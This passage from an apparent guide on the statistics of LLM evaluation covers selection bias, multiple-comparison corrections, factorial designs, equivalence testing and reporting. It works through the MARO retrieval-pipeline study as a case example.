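If the team picks the best of the four by their scores on the new questions, the winner's score will again be somewhat too high on average. With 150 questions, five runs of each configuration and the variances measured earlier, the excess is about 1.7 points if the four are equally good. The team can avoid this bias by naming its preferred configuration before the confirmation and reporting that configuration's score. If someone adjusts a prompt after seeing the results, the adjusted version needs new questions, because the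 results on these 150 have influenced it.

A team without spare questions can use cross-fitting on the ones it has. The result measures the average performance of the selection method over many splits, not that of the configuration the team will deploy. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this distinction. Its method, SIREN, fixes a shortlist of configurations, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions into one part for selection and one for scoring. In each split, it uses a weighted average over the shortlist instead of a single winner, because this smoother rule makes it possible to calculate a valid confidence interval.

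However, the weights in SIREN's main experiments are nearly equal. Two configurations scoring 80% and 86% would get weights of 48.5% and 51.5%. The estimate is then close to the average of the shortlist, whereas a team that plans to deploy only the winner wants an estimate for the winner alone. SIREN has a setting that puts more weight on the top score.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If the team tests eleven configurations against A at the 5% level and none truly differs from A, the chance of at least one significant result can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Comparing every pair increases the risk further because it requires more tests. Arawjo notes that a grid of 8 models and 5 prompts has 780 pairs.

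Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Suppose the team compares four shortlisted configurations with A:

| Configuration | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | Significant |
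| C | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 | Not significant; stop |
| H | 0.024 | 2 | 0.048 | Not significant |
| J | 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 | Not significant |

H's product is below 0.05, but the procedure has already stopped at C. This stopping rule makes the shrinking multipliers safe. Suppose three of the four configurations are no different from A. When the procedure reaches the first of these three, it has passed at most one other test, so the multiplier is still at least 3. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one of their three p-values is below 0.05/3, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

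Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Giummarra and colleagues compared an optimized prompt with the original in eight main tests. SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen had a p-value of 0.046, which Holm's method raised to 0.19. Both of GEPA's gains on MATH-500 remained significant, as did both of SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA.

Holm's method is conservative when the configurations are similar, because it doesn't use the correlation between their scores. Arawjo recommends two refinements for tests with fewer than 100 questions. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that some combinations of ties are impossible, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. The Romano–Wolf procedure estimates the correlations by resampling and needs at least 30 questions.

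Resampling can also show how large a lead the best of many candidates would have by chance. Marchenko and Somov compared 36 prompts with an original prompt on a set of online comments. They resampled the comments 4,000 times and subtracted each prompt's measured gain from its resampled gains, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The largest of the 36 gains still averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's measured gain of 1.9 points. On another task, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with an average of 1.4 expected by chance, and only 1.4% of the resamples produced a gain that large.

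None of these corrections makes the winner's score accurate. Even if F is significantly better than A on the questions used to select it, its measured lead is still too large.

### Reporting ties

A sweep on a small test set usually can't show which of the top few configurations is best. A numbered ranking hides this, so Arawjo's software puts configurations in the same rank band when the data don't distinguish them. The handbook team might report that F, C and H are tied at the top, then choose the cheapest or fastest of them.

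These ties can overlap. F may be indistinguishable from C, and C from H, while F is clearly better than H. In that case the team should say which configurations are tied with the leader.

### Learning about components from every run

A sweep can also show which parts of a pipeline matter. Suppose the team has two passage lengths, two prompts and two retrievers. A factorial design tests all eight combinations. The effect of passage length is then the average of four differences, each between two configurations that differ only in passage length. The same eight runs also give four such differences for the prompt and four for the retriever.

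Averaging four differences reduces run noise as much as running each configuration four times. With the variances measured earlier, it lowers the standard error of an effect on 50 questions from 5.9 points to 4.2. Changing one component at a time would take 16 runs to reach the same standard error, four of A and four of each of three variants. Question noise doesn't shrink in the same way, because all eight configurations answer the same questions.

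*RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a factorial design used to prepare for a competition in which every system had to write its answers with the same model. The team combined three ways of turning a question into search queries with two settings for each of five other components, for 96 configurations in total. A judge scored each configuration's answers to 100 questions for relevance, on a scale from −1 to 2.

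They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the 96 average scores among the components. The way of forming queries accounted for about three quarters of the variation (p < 0.0001), and the best setting was also the simplest, searching with the original question. No other component had a significant effect on its own, which let the team shorten the text it gave the model, and so answer faster, with little risk to quality.

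The analysis used only each configuration's average score, so the p-value is evidence that the effect was consistent across the other settings on these 100 questions, but not that it would hold on new ones. To test that, the team would have to calculate the effect separately for each question and use the spread of those 100 values.

The other limit is interactions, because a component's average effect is a good guide only if the effect is similar whatever the other settings are. In Hart and Weeger's study, for example, the detailed prompt raised faithfulness with four models but hardly at all with a fifth, so its average effect would overstate the benefit for a team using the fifth. Hart and Weeger therefore argue for testing the full grid, since a search that goes straight for the best configuration leaves most combinations untested and such patterns hidden.

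Interactions are also harder to measure. An interaction is a difference between two effects, each estimated from half of the configurations, so its standard error is twice that of an average effect. Ran and colleagues found one significant interaction, between the retrieval method and the prompt that generates alternative queries, with p = 0.03. But they tested 14 effects, and correcting for that with Holm's method raises the p-value to 0.39.

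They finally compared the best of the 96 configurations with a new version that first writes a hypothetical answer and uses it as an extra search query. Both averaged 1.75 for relevance on 100 questions, with the new version better on 8, worse on 7 and tied on 85. They chose the new version. Its score dropped to 1.199 in the live competition, where the questions and the grader were different. Judging from the scatter among the 96 configurations, picking the luckiest one probably explains only about 0.1 points of that drop. The system came third on the automatic leaderboard and won the final round, which people judged.

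## Deciding and reporting: a 100-question comparison from first run to verdict

*MARO*, a study from November 2026, shows how these steps work with real data, including a first run that made one system look better than it was. It describes a pipeline that answers policy researchers' questions from 245 reports on Korean regions. Five language-model agents work in sequence. A planner breaks up the question, a retriever fetches passages and drafts candidate answers, and a selector chooses among the drafts. A synthesizer then writes the final answer with citations, and a verifier records whether the sources support it. The developers compared this full pipeline with plain retrieval, which fetches the eight passages most similar to the question and writes an answer in one call.

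They also tested simpler and extended versions of their own pipeline. A "vector variant" runs one search, then writes a draft and a final answer, with no planner, selector or verifier. A "graph variant" does the same but adds facts from a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and policies extracted from the reports. Another version removes only the planner. The three extended versions add a rule for refusing to answer, extra passages found through the graph, or both.

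### Three runs of 100 questions

Of the 100 questions, 30 ask for a fact, 30 ask for a comparison, 30 require facts from several passages, and 10 have no answer in the reports. A language model drafted the questions and a professor checked every one. The developers last changed the pipeline's prompts two weeks before the questions existed, so they could not have tuned the prompts to the test.

Every configuration used the same generator, Qwen3-14B, and answered all the questions three times. A judge scored each answer's correctness as 0 (failure), 1 (partial success) or 2 (success). On the unanswerable questions, a clear refusal could earn a 2.

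The researchers averaged each question's paired differences over the three runs, then averaged across questions, and computed intervals by resampling whole questions. For example, on a question about trucks' share of registered vehicles and of fine-dust emissions, the full pipeline scored 2 in the first run and 0 in the third. Both scores count toward that question's single averaged difference.

| Full pipeline's lead over | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | 95% interval |
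|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | +0.150 | 0.000 | +0.030 | +0.060 | −0.080 to +0.200 |
| Vector variant | +0.140 | +0.040 | +0.110 | +0.097 | −0.017 to +0.213 |
| Graph variant | +0.190 | 0.000 | +0.020 | +0.070 | −0.023 to +0.163 |
| Version without planner | +0.140 | +0.020 | +0.040 | +0.067 | −0.030 to +0.167 |

The full pipeline scored higher than all four alternatives in run 1, but its leads fell to between 0.00 and 0.11 in runs 2 and 3. The four leads in run 1 were not independent evidence, because they all used the same answers from the full pipeline. Run 1 was also the full pipeline's best run. The full pipeline got the same score in all three runs on only 79 questions, compared with 97 for plain retrieval.

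All three extended versions scored 0.10 to 0.15 below the full pipeline in run 1 and above it in both later runs. A team that stopped after one run would probably have dropped all three extensions.

### What more runs could not show

The researchers then changed other parts of the test and recalculated the full pipeline's lead over plain retrieval.

| Analysis | Lead in correctness | 95% interval |
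|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +0.060 | −0.080 to +0.200 |
| Another generator, EXAONE 4.0 32B | −0.118 | −0.283 to +0.047 |
| Judge sees only the final answer | −0.010 | −0.157 to +0.130 |
| Only the 90 answerable questions | +0.141 | +0.015 to +0.274 |

With EXAONE as the generator, the full pipeline trailed in all three runs. More runs with Qwen would have given a more precise estimate for Qwen, but no information about EXAONE. Testing only with Qwen is fine for a team that will deploy Qwen, but not for one that expects to change models next quarter.

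In the main analysis, the judge also saw a record of each system's intermediate steps. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had the judge score the full pipeline's run-1 answers again with the verifier's part of the record removed. The score was the same for 95 of the 100 answers and higher with the full record for the other five. If those five changes were random, they would all go in the same direction one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The answer-only grading in the table is hard to interpret because it also hid the retrieved sources and used a different server.

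The unanswerable questions had the clearest effect. Plain retrieval refused all ten in every run. The full pipeline usually admitted that the figure was missing but then offered a related one, such as a bus subsidy from another year, and it never gave a clean refusal. It scored an average of 0.67 points lower than plain retrieval on these ten questions, which reduced its lead from 0.141 on the answerable questions to 0.060 overall. The researchers had chosen to make 10% of the questions unanswerable. If about 17% of users' questions were unanswerable, the two systems would tie, and above that plain retrieval would lead.

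Completeness, the share of a question's required points that an answer covers, gave a much more stable result. When the judge saw only the answers, the full pipeline scored 0.226 higher than plain retrieval (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344). It led clearly with either generator and either form of grading. Six human reviewers who didn't know which system had written each answer also preferred it, by 0.367, although they rated only run 1. Plain retrieval refused to answer 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run, which probably explains part of the gain.

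However, the vector and graph variants gained about as much over plain retrieval, between 0.222 and 0.233. The planner, selector and verifier therefore added no measurable completeness. Including drafting calls, the full pipeline made about 495 model calls per 100 questions, each of these variants made about 200, and plain retrieval made 100.

### Why an interval that includes zero does not prove equality

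The main analysis is inconclusive on correctness, so "no difference" would be a misleading summary. The interval runs from −0.080 to +0.200, so the full pipeline could be slightly worse than plain retrieval or better by up to a tenth of the whole scale. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.20, so it could easily have missed one of 0.10.

This misreading is common in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give an example with heart rates in two small groups. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.28, but the data can't rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute.

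An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, although no test can show that it is exactly zero. The usual method is two one-sided tests. The team first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +m or more, and the other checks whether they rule out one of −m or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the configurations are equivalent within the margin.

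The researchers used an equivalence margin of 0.15. With answer-only grading, the measured difference was −0.010, with a standard error of about 0.074. That is 2.2 standard errors below +0.15 and 1.9 above −0.15. Both distances exceed the 1.645 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the full pipeline and plain retrieval are equivalent in correctness within that margin. In the main analysis, the difference of +0.060 was only 1.3 standard errors below +0.15. The data ruled out the full pipeline being 0.15 worse but not its being 0.15 better, so they didn't establish equivalence.

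Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. The interval ran from −0.133 to +0.110 with answer-only grading and from −0.057 to +0.177 in the main analysis. It is a 90% interval because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error. The true difference can't be beyond the margin on both sides at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

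The verdict depends heavily on the equivalence margin, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 0.15. Both analyses would have established equivalence at a margin of 0.20, and neither would have at 0.10.

### Choosing the margin and the number of questions

A product team can often calculate its margin from costs. Suppose staff ask the handbook pipeline 2,000 questions a month, and each wrong answer costs $6 in staff time to correct. A gain of 5 percentage points prevents 100 wrong answers and saves $600 a month. If configuration B costs $600 a month more than A, the margin is 5 points, the smallest gain that covers the extra cost.

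Researchers without such costs need another way to justify their margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, because that is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points. Margins below 3 points would have been more informative, since systems equivalent within 3 points are also equivalent within 5.

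The team should set the margin before it sees the scores. Otherwise, it could pick one just wide enough to include its interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls a margin calculated from the results an "exclusion bound". Such a bound shows which differences the data rule out, but doesn't show that the remaining ones are unimportant. If the team set no margin in advance, it can still report that its test ruled out a lead above 0.20 and a deficit above 0.08.

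Establishing a tie takes slightly more questions than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V/m² = 8.56 × V/m²,

where V is again the variance of the paired difference. The 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failure on each side, because the measured difference could stray too far in either direction. With 20% discordant questions, showing that A and B are within 5 points of each other takes about 690 questions. If B is truly 2 points better, it takes about 1,400, because the true difference is then closer to the margin.

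*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has tables of the number of questions needed, but their formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28. The listed question counts therefore give 60% power instead of the stated 80%, and should be about 39% larger. Lakens uses the correct formula.

By the same formula, comparing the full pipeline with plain retrieval needed about 195 questions. With 100, the comparison had only about a 35% chance of establishing a tie within 0.15, even if the two systems were exactly equal.

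### From the interval to a decision

Lakens distinguishes four possible results, depending on whether the two configurations are significantly different and whether they are equivalent. For the handbook team's 5-point margin, they lead to these decisions:

| 90% interval within ±5 points? | 95% interval excludes zero? | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Any difference is too small to matter | Take the cheaper or simpler one |
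| Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | Take the cheaper or simpler one |
| No | Yes | One is better, perhaps by enough to matter | Take the better one if its likely gain covers its cost |
| No | No | Unresolved | Test more questions, or take the higher average if the choice is cheap and reversible |

In the single run on 50 handbook questions, B won seven discordant questions and A won four. The comparison is unresolved because its 90% Bonett–Price interval runs from about −6 to +17 points. Buskila's medical comparison established a tie by this standard. Adding retrieval to the general model changed its accuracy by 0.9 points, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to +3.1, so a team with a 5-point margin could omit the retriever and save the expense.

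For the Korean reports, these rules favor the graph variant over the full pipeline. The two were equivalent in correctness within 0.15, though only barely (p ≈ 0.05), and the graph variant had a similar gain in completeness with less than half the model calls. Its correctness was also borderline equivalent to that of plain retrieval. The researchers didn't correct these tests for the number of comparisons, so the findings of equivalence are tentative.

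The graph variant is weaker on unanswerable questions, where it scored about 0.94 points below plain retrieval. If more than about 9% of users' questions have no answer in the reports, its average correctness would be lower than plain retrieval's. The test set has only ten unanswerable questions, which is too few to measure this gap well. Before deploying the graph variant, a team should add more of them to the test set and check its logs to see how often users ask such questions.

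Writing more questions is worthwhile only if they would improve the decision enough to justify their cost. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) shows how to calculate the break-even cost, which is the most a follow-up study could be worth, from only the measured difference and its standard error. The break-even cost is higher when the evidence is weak. For the same p-value, it is also higher when the estimate is imprecise, because a wrong choice could then be more expensive.

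They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programs, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up as precise as the original study. The median break-even cost for a follow-up was about $3,500, and a $500,000 follow-up was worthwhile for only three programs. When more data is too expensive, their rule is to choose the option with the higher average.

### Teams need a choice, not proof

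A product manager could object that the team has to ship either A or B, so a result of "unresolved" doesn't help it choose. The manager could also object that a significance test favors A, the current configuration, for no good reason, since B replaces it only if the evidence for B is strong.

Manski (2026) makes this argument about medicine in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. Researchers usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment but a 10–20% chance of missing a better one, an imbalance with no basis in statistical theory. Hypothesis tests also don't account for how much harm each mistake would do. Manski recommends judging a decision rule by its regret, the expected loss from sometimes choosing the worse option.

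The handbook numbers support the objection. Suppose A and B cost the same to run, and the team takes whichever scores higher on its 50 questions. The standard error of the difference is 6.6 points. The expected loss is greatest when the true gap is about 5 points. The team then picks the worse configuration 23% of the time and loses 0.23 × 5 = 1.1 points on average. The expected loss is lower for smaller gaps because a wrong choice loses fewer points, and for larger gaps because a wrong choice is less likely.

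Suppose the team keeps A unless B is significantly better. If B is truly 11 points better, the team will still keep A 62% of the time, for an expected loss of 6.8 points of accuracy. The worst-case expected loss under this rule is about six times that of choosing the configuration with the higher average.

So the manager is right about a change to a prompt or a passage length that the team can undo in minutes. If B costs more to run, the team can subtract from B's lead the gain needed to cover that cost, then apply the same rule. If the gain needed is 5 points, B's 6-point lead becomes a net lead of 1 point, which still slightly favors B.

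In an example from Arawjo, a student tries eight prompts on 20 questions and picks the one with the highest score, which is not the best prompt 43% of the time. That figure is a weaker reason for caution than it seems, because it includes picks that are only slightly worse than the best, and choosing one of those does little harm. A better reason to use more questions is that they can rule out bad options. Arawjo's corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 questions, but 97% of the time with 80.

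The objection is weaker when a choice is hard to undo. Moving to a new database or signing a year's contract with a model provider may take months to reverse, and running a few hundred more questions can take little time by comparison. The calculation also assumes that the measured difference is unbiased. If a judge scores long answers higher, choosing the higher average will favor the configuration that writes them.

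The team also has to report its decision as a choice. It can deploy B because B scored higher, but it shouldn't tell customers that B is 6 points more accurate.

### What to report

A short table is enough for most comparisons. This one describes the full pipeline against plain retrieval:

| Item | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number, origin, share with no answer | 100, written for the study, 10% unanswerable |
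| Runs | Number per configuration, how averaged | 3, averaged within each question |
| Paired difference | Size, direction and scale | +0.060 for the full pipeline, on a 0–2 scale |
| Interval | Level, limits and method | 95%, −0.080 to +0.200, resampling whole questions |
| Margin | Smallest difference that matters, reason, when chosen | 0.15, no reason given; tie not established |
| Judge | Exact model and instructions, what it saw, agreement with people | Gemma 4 31B; saw intermediate steps; same correctness score as a human reviewer 66% of the time |
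| Configurations tried | All of them, including rejected ones | 10, including one that only regraded existing answers |
| Cost | Model calls or money per question | About 5 calls against 1 |
| Decision | What the team chose and why | Unresolved on correctness; more complete, but so are cheaper variants |

For comparison with the agreement figure, two human reviewers in this study gave an answer the same correctness score only 51% of the time.

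If the team corrected its judge with human labels, Arawjo's checklist also calls for reporting how the team sampled the labeled answers, which correction it used and how many human labels the result was equivalent to. Singh also recommends reporting how many questions went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. In one of Singh's examples, two ways of compressing the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. But 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right, so users who switched would notice far more change than the averages suggest.

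The report should also name the scoring software and its settings. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23% to 57%.

Published papers rarely include even the basic statistics. The 16% figure mentioned at the outset, which Arawjo also cites, comes from *Measuring what Matters*. The paper started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, then used keywords, a language model and finally expert reviewers to narrow these to the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. About 71 of those used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

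Arawjo describes the 16% as the share of papers that report any statistics. That description is slightly too broad, because a paper could report other statistics and not be counted. The figure is also approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately across the review's questions. It covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, and it excludes company reports published outside these conferences. It can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

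More recent sources suggest that statistical practice in AI evaluation still needs much improvement. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference blog post, describes the use of existing statistical methods as uneven. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance that includes a section on analyzing and reporting results, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

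Claims of equivalence may have even less support. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed about as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and five gave too little information to assess. None released question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim, so readers couldn't run the paired test.
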